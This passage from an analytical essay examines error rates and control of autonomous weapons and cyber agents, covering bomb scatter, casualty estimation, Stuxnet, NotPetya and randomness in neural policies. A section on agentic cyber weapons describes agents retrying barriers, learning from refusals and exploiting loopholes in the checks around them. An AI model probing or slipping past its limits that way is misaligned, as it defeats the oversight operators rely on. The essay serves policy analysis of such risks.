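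Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official assigned to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the rewrite because he trusted the military to prioritise reliability. Armies do have a strong incentive to avoid weapons that don't work, but their incentive to avoid false alarms is weaker. A classifier that flags every rocket launcher and a few civilian lorries may look excellent to a unit under rocket fire.

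The number of weapons used matters as well as their error rate. A weapon that attacks the wrong object once in a hundred uses would make about two wrong attacks in 200 uses and about 500 in 50,000. The Pentagon is planning for large numbers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the start date for the new command, whose mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The milestones Vincent lists cover robotics careers, acquisition powers and the choice of a commander, but do not include a reliability standard.

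### Circular error probable

For bombs and shells, planners summarise accuracy with the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of a weapon's shots land. Suppose that a weapon's errors from east to west and from north to south are independent, and that each follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. The scatter is then unbiased, because the shots centre on the aim point, and circular, because they spread equally in every direction. The chance that a shot lands at a distance $R$ greater than $r$ is

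$$P(R > r) = e^{-r^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Half the shots land beyond the CEP, so setting $r$ equal to the CEP makes this probability one half:

$$e^{-\mathrm{CEP}^2/(2\sigma^2)} = \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad 2\sigma^2 = \frac{\mathrm{CEP}^2}{\ln 2}$$

Putting that value back into the first formula removes $\sigma$:

$$P(R > r) = 2^{-(r/\mathrm{CEP})^2}$$

With a CEP of 5 metres, $2^{-4}$ or 6.25% of shots land more than 10 metres (twice the CEP) from the aim point, about 0.2% land beyond 15 metres, and only one in 65,536 lands beyond 20. If a school is 100 metres away, a planner can focus on the bomb's blast and fragments and almost ignore the chance that the bomb itself hits the school.

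The best argument for the error-rate view comes from the same arithmetic. For example, a commander might need to destroy a rocket launcher in a village, 60 metres from an occupied house. One option is to fire unguided shells with a CEP of 100 metres. About 78% of them would land more than 60 metres from the launcher, and it would take about 145 shells on average to land one within 10 metres of it. The other option is a single missile with a CEP of 5 metres, whose neural network has a 1% chance of steering it to the wrong vehicle. Rejecting the missile because its network might err, and then shelling the village, would put the people living there in more danger.

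The comparison assumes that the commander must attack now and has only those two weapons, but waiting until the launcher leaves the village might be better than using either. It also assumes that the 1% figure is correct for that village on that day.

### Estimating and approving civilian casualties

American planners use a procedure called collateral damage estimation to forecast civilian harm from a weapon's scatter and blast. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sets it out in Instruction 3160.01, older versions of which are public. It has five levels, and analysts stop at the first level that shows the risk is low.

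At the first level, planners confirm the target and look for civilian or protected objects nearby. Next they check whether any of these objects lie within the hazard radius for a broad class of weapon, a distance that allows for both warhead effects and delivery error. If any do, planners repeat the check for particular weapons. At the fourth level they look for ways to reduce the danger, such as delaying the fuse so the bomb buries itself before exploding, or choosing an angle of attack that puts a wall between the blast and a neighbouring building.

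If civilians are still at risk, the analysts estimate casualties at the fifth level. They multiply the affected floor area of each building by the number of people expected per unit of area at that time of day, then by the fraction likely to be hurt. Suppose a strike at night would affect 400 square metres of flats that usually hold three people per 100 square metres. If planners expect half of the twelve occupants to become casualties, the estimate is six.

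A casualty threshold then determines who may approve the strike. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any air strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, who ran the air campaign, later said that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld approved them all. In 2016 *USA Today* reported that the thresholds in the campaign against Islamic State ranged from zero to ten, depending on the target's location and value.

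A threshold of 30 expected civilian deaths moves hard decisions to more senior people, but it does not make a strike expected to kill 29 lawful. An attack expected to kill one civilian can be disproportionate if it gains almost nothing, and the proportionality rule contains no fixed number above which every attack is illegal. The threshold also works only if the estimate is roughly right, because the decision on a strike expected to kill no civilians goes to a junior commander, however many people the strike eventually kills.

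According to the instruction, its estimates leave out weapon malfunctions, delivery errors by the crew and passing civilians whose presence nobody could reasonably predict. The calculation also depends on analysts first confirming that the target is what they think it is. If a network mistakes a lorry for the target after launch, the estimate still describes the surroundings of the original target.

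### Failure rates written into rules

Governments have sometimes written a tolerable failure rate into a rule. The closest precedent for autonomous weapons, which the ICRC compares to landmines, is Amended Protocol II, the 1996 agreement on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves, and no more than 10% may fail to do so within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that makes it harmless, usually because a battery runs down. Together the two mechanisms must leave no more than one mine in a thousand working after 120 days.

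For every thousand active mines, up to 100 may survive the first deadline but only one may survive the second. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, the back-up may fail on at most 1% of the remaining mines. Nothing in the mechanism distinguishes a child from a soldier, and these limits apply only to how long a mine stays dangerous, not to how often it injures a child while it is active.

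The United States also set a maximum failure rate for cluster weapons, and later loosened it. Submunitions are the small bombs that a larger shell, rocket or bomb releases, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. In January 2001 William Cohen, the defense secretary, set a goal that at least 99% of submunitions in new weapons would work. In 2008 a later secretary, Robert Gates, issued a policy that after 2018 American forces would use only cluster weapons that left no more than 1% of their armed submunitions unexploded, across the range of conditions they were meant for.

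The department did not replace its old stocks in time. In November 2017 Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary, dropped the deadline and let commanders approve the older weapons until enough replacements were available. Newly bought weapons had to either meet the 1% limit or have advanced features that reduced the danger from unexploded submunitions. In 2023 the United States sent Ukraine artillery shells whose submunitions had a failure rate of no more than 2.35%, according to the Pentagon. One common type of shell releases 72 submunitions, so at that rate each shell would leave between one and two unexploded on average.

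Field results also cast doubt on the stated error rates. Israel's M85 submunition, which has a self-destruct fuse, failed about 1% of the time in tests. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Norwegian People's Aid and the bomb-disposal specialist Colin King examined places where it had landed and put the real rate at about 10%. Tests understated the failure rate even though a submunition is far simpler than a neural network.

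Rules on accidental nuclear detonation allow only much smaller probabilities. In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon with the agency that built American warheads, limited the chance that faulty components would cause a nuclear explosion before anyone sent the arming signal. The chance could be no more than one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each accident, such as a fire or plane crash. A separate rule required that if the warhead's conventional explosive went off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT be no more than one in a million.

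Engineers cannot crash a million armed bombers to measure how often a warhead would detonate, so they estimate the rate by building separate barriers, testing each one and calculating how likely they are to fail together. If three barriers each fail once in a thousand accidents, and their failures are independent, all three will fail in one accident in a billion. Some barriers let power through only after a particular coded signal. Other parts are designed to fail early in a fire, so that the warhead can no longer detonate by the time the heat destroys the barriers. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which may not hold in a fire because it can damage several parts at once.

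These cases support the error-rate view by showing that governments can accept a stated chance of a terrible mistake. They are less helpful for estimating that chance for a neural policy. Mine and warhead designers work with known mechanisms that must switch off or stay off. A targeting network has to decide correctly about objects it has never seen, and engineers cannot divide it into separate parts and multiply their failure rates.

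### A wrong target is not a wide miss

Bombs scatter around the aim point, and large misses are rarer than small ones, so planners know where to look for the civilians at risk. Testers can also measure this scatter by dropping the same type of bomb many times. But when a neural network picks the wrong object, the weapon goes to wherever that object is, perhaps three kilometres away.

CEP can almost completely hide such an error. Suppose a missile lands around lorry A with a CEP of 5 metres whenever its network follows the correct lorry, but on 8% of launches the network sends it to lorry B, three kilometres away. The radius that contains half of all the shots is now the $r$ for which

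$$0.92\left(1 - 2^{-(r/5)^2}\right) = 0.5$$

The CEP has risen by 30 centimetres, to about 5.3 metres, while the share of shots landing more than 15 metres from the target has risen from 0.2% to about 8.2%. CEP is a median, so it is a poor measure of rare, very large errors.

Collateral damage estimates have the same gap. If $q$ is the chance of attacking the wrong object, the expected civilian casualties are

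$$E = (1-q)H_{\text{intended}} + qH_{\text{elsewhere}}$$

where the two values of $H$ are the casualties expected from a strike on the intended target and from a strike on the wrong one. The standard procedure estimates only $H_{\text{intended}}$. Suppose lorry A is alone on an empty road and lorry B carries five civilians, all of whom would die in a strike. The usual estimate is zero, but with $q$ at 8% the expected number of deaths is 0.4. A commander could allow for this after learning both $q$ and what the network is likely to confuse with the target. The error-rate view is at its weakest when the commander has a figure for $q$ and no idea what $H_{\text{elsewhere}}$ might be.

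This kind of mistake predates neural networks. In May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs and killed three people. Planners had meant to strike a Yugoslav arms agency but had worked out the wrong location for it. The bombs landed where the crew aimed them, a few hundred metres from the agency's building. A calculation based on the bombs' circular error probable (CEP) would have put the chance of a miss that large at effectively zero.

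Older automatic weapons have also misidentified targets. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery, whose software followed rules programmers had written, classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Supporters of the error-rate view can fairly say that armies have always lived with wrong-target errors as well as scatter, but armies have not been able to measure those errors as reliably as they measure where bombs land.

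The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in a 2026 paper that trained networks make this older problem worse. Engineers could trace a Patriot failure through the system's explicit rules. A network learns its rules from data, and its performance can drop without warning when conditions differ from its training data. For example, ARI says a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do poorly on images of Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. The model may also give wrong answers with high confidence, so its operators would get no signal to stop.

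ARI wants Congress to make suppliers document a system's training data, known failures and suitable uses before they win a contract. It also wants to require at least five seconds for a human decision before a lethal strike, with exceptions for urgent defence. The documentation would support the error-rate view more than the five-second minimum, because a commander could learn from it what sort of object the network confuses with a target. A person can reject an obvious bus in five seconds, but probably can't work out whether a blurred lorry is carrying drainpipes.

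NSPM-11 distinguishes reliability from robustness. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. An error rate from a test range is evidence of reliability, but a commander sending a weapon into an unfamiliar city also needs robustness. The memorandum requires both but does not specify how much of either is enough. A separate statistical problem is that testers may not be able to measure very rare wrong-target actions.

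### Jamming in Ukraine

An ordinary guided weapon can also become less accurate than it was in tests when conditions change. The American Excalibur artillery shell, for example, steers by GPS satellite signals, which are faint by the time they reach the ground. A jammer can drown them out with radio noise, and the shell then has to rely on internal motion sensors, whose errors grow during the flight.

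Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in March 2024 that about 70% of Excalibur shells had hit their targets when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, the figure was 6%. A crew would need about 1.4 shells per hit at the first rate and about 17 at the second. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2024, citing Ukrainian assessments, that Ukraine had stopped using the shells because so few were hitting their targets.

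The CEP formula gives a rough idea of how much the scatter grew. Suppose that a "hit" meant landing within a fixed distance of the target, and that the scatter stayed circular and centred on the aim point. A fall in the hit rate from 70% to 6% would then mean that the CEP grew by a factor of about 4.4, and that the circle containing half the shells covered about 19 times as much ground. This is only an illustration, because jammed shells may not follow that pattern and some failures may have had other causes. Even so, an officer who kept using the old figure to judge the danger to nearby houses would have badly underestimated it.

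A conventional shell lost most of its accuracy within weeks because an enemy changed the conditions. This counts against the error-rate view, but it also weakens the claim that networks are uniquely untrustworthy, since any weapon's known error rate applies only to the conditions in which it was tested. Directive 3000.09 recognises this limit in principle. It requires a way to detect changes in the operating environment that could cause failures, and further testing when those changes matter.

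The change was comparatively easy to detect with Excalibur because crews knew the coordinates they had fired at and drones could film the craters. A direct hit on a misidentified object would leave no visible miss, so the strike may be recorded as a success. To keep the error rate up to date, someone would have to find out what each strike had destroyed, often in enemy-held territory.

An enemy can also direct a network's errors at targets of the enemy's choosing. Jamming scatters shells over a wider area but gives the jammer little control over where each one falls. An opponent who learns that a classifier mistakes pipe lorries for launchers can park pipe lorries wherever a strike would help the opponent, including outside a hospital. An error rate measured before the opponent discovered this weakness would not include those strikes.

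## The view that fixed limits can contain a variable system

On the third view, a network's behaviour will vary, but a fixed rule enforced by something other than the network can limit where and when the system has effects. The limit might be a boundary on a map, a time after which the weapon switches off, or a list of computer addresses that the system may reach. This approach is meant to avoid relying on a known error rate, which an enemy can change.

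Suppose that $b$ is the chance that a network tries to act outside its permitted area during a mission, and that $f$ is the chance that the limit fails to stop such an attempt. The chance of an effect outside the area is then

$$P(\text{effect outside}) = b \times f \le f$$

This result is attractive because nobody has to know $b$. However often the network strays, and even if that rate changes from week to week, the chance of harm outside the area cannot exceed $f$. The drone's policy, for example, follows lorry B instead of lorry A on 8% of launches. If B has driven beyond the boundary, and the boundary fails once in a thousand attempts, the drone will attack B on about one launch in 12,500. Even if an enemy could make the network follow B every time, the rate would rise only to one in a thousand. Engineers can also test a boundary far more thoroughly than a network, because the boundary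 check only compares a position with a line on a map.

The limit does not prevent errors inside the area. If both lorries are within the boundary, the drone still follows the wrong one on 8% of launches. Fixed limits therefore work best when a rule can separate the target from everything around it. This is rarely possible on a road, but software can sometimes precisely distinguish one computer from every other. The best precedents therefore come from cyber operations.

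### How attackers can aim a cyber weapon

Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin, three American specialists in computer security and policy, argued in 2017 that cyber weapons can be targeted. They were responding to a common belief that malicious software, or malware, is inherently indiscriminate because it spreads. They divided a cyber weapon into a penetration component, which gets into a computer, and a payload, which does the damage. A weapon can enter thousands of computers and damage only one if its payload runs only on the intended machine.

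They call a weapon targetable if attackers can direct it at targets they have explicitly chosen and it does as little significant harm as possible to anyone else. This takes careful technical design. The payload has to compare the machine it has reached with a description of the target. An internet address alone is a poor description, because addresses change and several organisations may share one machine. The type and arrangement of the attached equipment identify the target better, and serial numbers are better still. The weapon must also not harm the machines it passes through or clog the network as it spreads.

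It also takes detailed intelligence, usually much more than a bombing does. The attackers have to know what the target looks like and what else depends on it. In one of the trio's examples, someone attacks a foreign ministry's mail server without knowing that the health ministry uses it too. Attackers may have to break in beforehand to learn such things. If the weapon will be out of contact with its operators, it may have to gather some of the information itself.

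Their evidence is four attacks that, by their account, did no significant damage beyond their targets. Two were floods of internet traffic that blocked websites in Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008. The others were the sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges and the destruction of files at Sony Pictures in 2014. Only the Iranian case is a real test of the argument, because floods of traffic do not spread from machine to machine, and the attackers at Sony spent months exploring the network and choosing what to destroy.

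The three also consider whether hospitals and other protected bodies could put a machine-readable tag on their computers, which a weapon would check before acting. They see several problems. An army could put a hospital's tag on its own computers, and checking for a tag might reveal the intrusion. A weapon might also find a tagged machine that exactly matches its target description. Its designers would have to decide in advance, without knowing the circumstances, whether the tag or the match should take precedence.

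### Control measures since 1982

Limits of this kind are nearly as old as malware. *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage and Propagation* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) surveys 18 pieces of malware from 1982 to 2012. Stoned, a virus from 1987, did not infect the same disk twice. Melissa, which spread by email in 1999, sent itself to no more than 50 contacts from each victim's address book. The first version of Conficker, in 2008, skipped computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout.

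The survey calls a control passive if the code observes its surroundings and follows built-in rules, and active if someone outside decides what the code does next. The operators of Flame, a spying tool that researchers identified in 2012, had an active control because they could send a command that wiped it from an infected machine. Active controls keep a person involved but need a connection, so a weapon for a plant that is cut off from the internet has to rely mostly on passive ones.

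Many of these measures protected the attacker rather than bystanders. Some malware, for example, shuts down when it detects that an analyst is examining it. The survey shows that programmers can build limits into code that spreads, but it provides little information on how often they did so to protect bystanders.

The Morris worm shows how a limit can fail when it is applied at random. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself across a network. It was supposed to leave a machine alone if the machine already had a copy, but Morris made it skip this check at random one time in seven so that it would be harder to remove. That rate was far too high for a program that tried to copy itself so often. A machine that the worm reached 20 times would have a chance of $1 - (6/7)^{20}$, or about 95%, of receiving at least one extra copy. The worm spread much faster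 than Morris had expected. It reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, and slowed much of the network.

### Stuxnet

The best precedent for this view is Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while showing operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

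The Stuxnet worm spread far beyond Natanz. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, a February 2011 analysis by the security company Symantec, counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010. Roughly 60% were in Iran, and the rest were in more than 150 countries. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. From there the worm had reached computers in 1,800 network domains, apparently through the organisations' business partners.

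The payload did nothing on almost all these machines because it acted only when it found a particular industrial configuration, with certain controllers connected to particular types and numbers of motor drives. With so many infections, the target description had to be very specific. The expected number of wrong attacks is $N \times f$, where $N$ is the number of computers a worm reaches by mistake and $f$ is the chance that one of them matches the description. Among 100,000 machines, a description that fitted one computer in a thousand would have led to about 100 wrong attacks. A description that combined three independent features, each present on one machine in a hundred, would fit one in a million, and the expected number would fall to 0.1. Real industrial features tend to occur together, so the designers could not just multiply their frequencies, but they seem to have chosen an arrangement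 that existed in very few places.

Stuxnet also shows how a variable process can have a predictable result. The versions released in March and April 2010 were almost identical, yet the March version accounts for 69% of the infections Symantec traced. Symantec suggests that the March version may have started on a less well-protected computer, or that the company's sample may have been skewed. Anyone who had read the payload's rule could have predicted what would happen on an infected computer, even though nobody could have predicted which computers the worm would infect.

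The limits on Stuxnet's spread worked less well than the limits on its damage. The worm had an expiry date of 24 June 2012, after which it would not install itself on new machines. Raymond and colleagues write that it was also meant to delete itself from a USB stick after three infections, and to delete itself altogether after 21 days, but that neither control worked. Symantec, however, describes the USB limit as one reason each infected computer passed the worm to so few others.

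Stuxnet's makers appear to have given up some containment for greater reach. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the oldest known version was circulating by November 2007 and spread only through the project files of one industrial program. Later versions had many more ways to spread. Bellovin, Landau and Lin think the makers had a practical reason to avoid damage elsewhere because the worm had to stay hidden while it broke centrifuges month after month. An attacker who does not need secrecy has less reason to avoid such damage.

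### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malware known as NotPetya began destroying data on computers in Ukraine. Attackers had hidden it in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies there used. In 2020, the United States charged six officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, over this and other attacks, but no court has tried them.

By one estimate, NotPetya was more concentrated in its target country than Stuxnet. The security company ESET found 80% of NotPetya infections in Ukraine, according to PortSwigger's *Russia accused of being responsible for one of 2017's biggest cybersecurity incidents*. The two differed more in what they did to other computers. Rovner (2017) points out in *Are Cyber Weapons Too Dangerous to Use?* that Stuxnet, unlike NotPetya, checked that it had found its target before doing damage.

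The infection of the American drug company Merck shows how NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine. An expert for Merck's insurers concluded that the malware came in through a server in the company's Ukrainian office, according to Appellate Law NJ's *A "Hostile/Warlike" Exclusion in an Insurance Policy Does Not Bar Coverage*. It infected 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes (PropertyCasualty360's *Merck Cyberattack Damages Don't Fall Within Policy Exclusion for 'Hostile/Warlike Action'* (2023)), too fast for any supervisor to follow or stop. In total, it infected more than 40,000 Merck machines, about as many computers as Stuxnet had infected outside Iran. NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, according to a court summary, New Jersey Courts' *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. vs. Ace*.

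NotPetya cost the shipping company Maersk an estimated $300 million (The Maritime Executive's *Six Russian GRU Agents Indicted in Connection with NotPetya Attack*) and may have cost as much as $10 billion worldwide (CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks*). A hospital group in Pennsylvania also lost critical systems, including those for surgery and radiology, for about a week, and its administrative systems for almost a month (the Justice Department's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020).

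The attackers had done some targeting by choosing a program used mainly by companies operating in Ukraine, but this determined only where the attack began. The malware could spread abroad through any multinational with a Ukrainian office, and nothing in the payload stopped it from destroying data there. The British government blamed the malware's "indiscriminate design". Since it also hit Russian companies, the attackers probably did not want all of the damage, although they may not have cared much. An outside limit therefore has to control the damaging action as well as the starting point.

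An older sabotage tool, fast16, had a looser limit on its payload than Stuxnet did. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne described it in April 2026 and dated it to 2005. It spread by itself through a facility so that machines throughout the site would produce the same wrong answers, but it tampered only with high-precision calculation software (The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Pre-Stuxnet fast16* (2026)). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*, it targeted three engineering programs, one of which Iran is believed to have used. Engineers also used these programs for crash tests and structural analysis. If fast16 checked for the software but not its owner, a copy that escaped could have corrupted a car maker's safety calculations.

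### Effects beyond the listed machine

Limiting which computers a weapon may damage does not limit who gets hurt. The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, a chapter of a 2009 report by an American expert committee, explains that the indirect effects of a cyberattack almost always matter more than the direct ones, whereas the direct effects of a bomb usually matter most. Cyberattackers usually want to affect the machinery a computer controls or the decisions people base on its data, rather than the computer itself. The direct damage may be easy to reverse, for instance by restoring deleted files from a backup, but a power cut or a bad decision in the meantime is not.

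Suppose that an agent's list of permitted targets contains a single server, which an enemy headquarters shares with three clinics. The agent can obey the list exactly by disabling only that server, and the clinics will still lose their records. A better list would prevent this only if its author knew about the clinics. The committee warns that tiny details of how a system is set up can change the outcome of an attack, and that planners often cannot reliably predict how effects will cascade from one system to another.

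In October 2016, attackers sent a flood of traffic to Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites. Many people could not reach Twitter, Spotify or *The New York Times*, although the attackers had not flooded any of those sites.

A milder attack is not always safer. Bellovin, Landau and Lin note that a system may cope well when a computer it depends on disappears, because its programmers planned for a lost connection. If that computer keeps running but sends corrupted data, the system may act on the data. Stuxnet largely avoided these problems because the Natanz plant was isolated and few outside systems relied on its centrifuges. Most computers an army might want to attack have many more connections.

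### Clean-up, copying and bad intelligence

Even an infection that does no damage creates work for its victim. A company that finds an intruder's code cannot be sure what the code has done, so the usual advice is to wipe the machine and reinstall everything. This takes about as much work whether or not the payload ran. If cleaning each of the roughly 40,000 Stuxnet infections outside Iran took two hours, which is only a guess, the total would be 80,000 hours, or more than 40 years of one person's working time. Symantec called these infections "collateral damage" even though they broke no centrifuges.

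Rovner thinks critics exaggerate the lasting harm. He and the computer scientist Tyler Moore studied what happened after Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. They found that people and businesses kept using the internet much as before, and that most states kept cooperating with the United States on security. These findings counter the fear that such operations would destroy trust in the internet, but they do not show who paid for the clean-up. Rovner wrote only two months after NotPetya and acknowledged that it might change his view.

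Another objection is that other people can reuse the code. Unlike a bomb, malware leaves copies behind, and whoever finds one can keep the code that gains entry and remove the limits. Researchers later found IRONGATE, a program by a different group that borrowed some of Stuxnet's techniques. Rovner mentions reports that NotPetya used tools that might have been stolen from the US National Security Agency. If so, the agency's own rules for using them did not protect Merck from the attack.

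Attackers can make their tools harder to copy. The makers of Gauss, a spying tool from 2012, encrypted its payload so that only a computer with the right characteristics would unlock it, and researchers had not read it when Raymond and colleagues wrote. Attackers can also tell software companies about the security hole after an operation so they can close it. But encrypting the payload does not hide the general idea, and an agency that discloses a hole gives up a tool it might want again.

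The most serious difficulty for the precedent is that a limit enforces its written description of the target even when that description is wrong. Raymond and colleagues write that control is "only as good as the intelligence informing its development". A limit may remove variation between runs, but it does not correct misidentification. If the address on the permitted list now belongs to a dental practice, the limit will direct every copy of the weapon to that practice.

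Good intelligence and testing are also expensive. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet may have taken five to ten core developers six months, not counting testers and managers, and that they would have needed a replica of the plant's equipment. A government might do that for one nuclear site, but probably not for hundreds of ordinary servers. The antivirus company ESET argues more broadly that the effects of released malware are hard to predict, and that those who release it can lose control of it. ESET has a commercial interest in warning about malware, but the Morris worm and the failure of Stuxnet's limits on spreading support its argument.

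### When an agent chooses its own path

Stuxnet's checks were ordinary code, which people can read before release. Outside researchers, with no help from Stuxnet's makers, worked out what would trigger the payload. A government lawyer reviewing such a weapon could ask a programmer to point to the rule that protects other factories.

An agent makes its choices during the operation, so reviewers cannot read them beforehand. Csernatoni and Pawlak contrast agents with a standard product, which testers can approve because it "behaves the same way every time". An agent may pass a security assessment today and act less safely next month, in another environment or with new tools. They are writing about European product certification, but a lawyer reviewing an agent-based cyber weapon would have the same problem.

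Agents also weaken the division between penetration and payload. In Stuxnet, the code that spread the worm was separate from the code that damaged centrifuges, so the makers could put a strict check on the damaging code. An agent that can run commands can explore a system, copy a file or delete a database with the same general tools, so there is no single place where a designer could check all its harmful actions.

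Designers could restore part of that division by letting the agent choose only the route. The agent would find its way to the enemy server, and a separate fixed program would check that the server matched a description of the target before disabling it. This would keep Stuxnet's most useful feature, the fixed check on the target. But the check would not control what the agent did on the way, and the agent could crash a water utility's computers before the check ran.

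A list of permitted addresses would also restrict the agent's route, if something outside the agent enforced it. Enforcement is simplest when the agent runs on the operator's own computers and all its traffic leaves through one gateway. It is harder with a self-copying tool like the one planned for ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's cyber agent project. The copies would run on machines that the Army does not control, so any limit would have to travel with them. The operator also cannot list machines that the tool has yet to discover. A short list might stop the agent from reaching its target, while a list that covered a whole hosting company would let it into the dental practice's computers.

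A deeper problem with the inequality that makes this view attractive is that it treats $f$, the chance that the limit fails, as a fixed number that does not depend on the network. An agent that meets a barrier may try again in another way. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through, 500 attempts would give a 39% chance of at least one success. The real chance may be higher, because the agent can learn from each refusal. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite work by a US government testing centre which found that agents with flexible tools can exploit loopholes in the rules and checks around them. Run-to-run variation then helps the agent search for gaps, and the $f$ that engineers measured with random errors may be far too low.

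Outside limits can still be useful. A barrier with no gap will stop 500 attempts as well as it stops one, and engineers can build barriers simple enough to check thoroughly. In runtime assurance, for example, a simple monitor overrides a complex controller. Csernatoni and Pawlak themselves want clear limits on what agents may do, logs of their actions, and a means of suspending an agent whose behaviour changes. These measures depend on someone being able to see what the agent is doing and reach it in time, which is difficult when the agent has to stay silent inside an enemy's network.

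Expert opinion at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, has become more cautious as the technology has changed. In 2013 Raymond and colleagues, two of whom taught there, believed that cyber weapons could be designed to affect "only specific systems and organizations". Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the academy's Army Cyber Institute write in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that agents now present a "control deficit", because the technology is advancing faster than the means to use it responsibly. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) goes further and argues that fully autonomous cyber weapons could lead to catastrophe. Its proposals include non-digital back-ups for essential services, which would remain available if the limits on an agent failed.

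In its cyber strategy of March 2026, the White House promises to adopt agents in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. Limits must meet stricter demands when agents are used at scale, as they did for Stuxnet.

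## Where the variation comes from and how much can be removed

A limit placed outside a network leaves the network's variation unchanged. Engineers can also try to reduce the variation, and how much they can remove depends on its cause. They can switch off a deliberate random draw with one setting, and remove rounding differences if they accept somewhat slower computation. Other variation comes from a system's training and surroundings, and more exact arithmetic does not reduce it.

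### Sampling and temperature

A policy that chooses among separate options first gives each option a score, called a logit. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of option $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the operator or supplier chooses. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores, and a high one shrinks them. Suppose that, for the drone sent after lorry A, following A scores 3.8, following lorry B scores 1.4 and breaking off scores 0. At a temperature of 1, these scores produce the earlier probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%.

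| Temperature | Follow A | Follow B | Break off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the rate of choosing the wrong lorry by a factor of ten. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the option with the highest score, a method called greedy decoding.

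Setting the temperature to zero helps only if the network gives the right option the highest score. If dust on the lens swapped the scores of the two lorries, the drone would follow the wrong one every time at temperature zero, whereas at temperature 1 it would still follow the right one on 8% of launches.

Language models use the same formula to choose each token (a word or part of a word), so a long answer involves thousands of draws. The draws come from a generator, and a starting number called the seed determines the generator's whole sequence. An operator who records the seed can repeat the draws without turning sampling off, if the scores are also the same.

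Customers can't always set the temperature. According to *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Anthropic model of that name accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or no setting at all. A developer building a targeting agent on the model through AWS could not request greedy decoding.

Engineers usually use reinforcement learning to train networks that fly or steer machines. During training, the networks need randomness to discover actions they would otherwise never try. A typical network outputs an average and a spread for each control, such as the angle of a rudder. After training, engineers can ignore the spread and use the average, usually with little loss of performance.

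Randomness can help when a system can't distinguish between two situations that require different actions. For example, a drone with no memory or compass might be looking for a vehicle on the road between two identical-looking crossroads. It should turn right at one and left at the other, but a deterministic policy receives the same image at both and turns the same way, so it always fails from one of them. A policy that turns at random will get it right about half the time from either. Giving the drone a compass would be a better solution than having it turn at random.

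### Rounding and near-tied tokens

At temperature zero a language model ought to repeat itself exactly, but in practice it often doesn't. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Horace He gives this example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company in September 2025:

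$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is so small compared with $10^{20}$ that rounding removes it. In the second, the two huge numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. He also added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, although the true total was zero.

A network works out each score by adding up thousands of products, and changing the order of addition can alter the score's last digits. This usually doesn't affect the output, because one token is well ahead, but it can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it wrote "know". In another run on the same question, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have".

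The chosen token then becomes part of the input for the next one. After a single flip, the two runs are continuing different texts, and they may drift further apart. If each token has an independent chance $p$ of flipping, the chance that two runs differ somewhere within $L$ tokens is

$$1 - (1-p)^L$$

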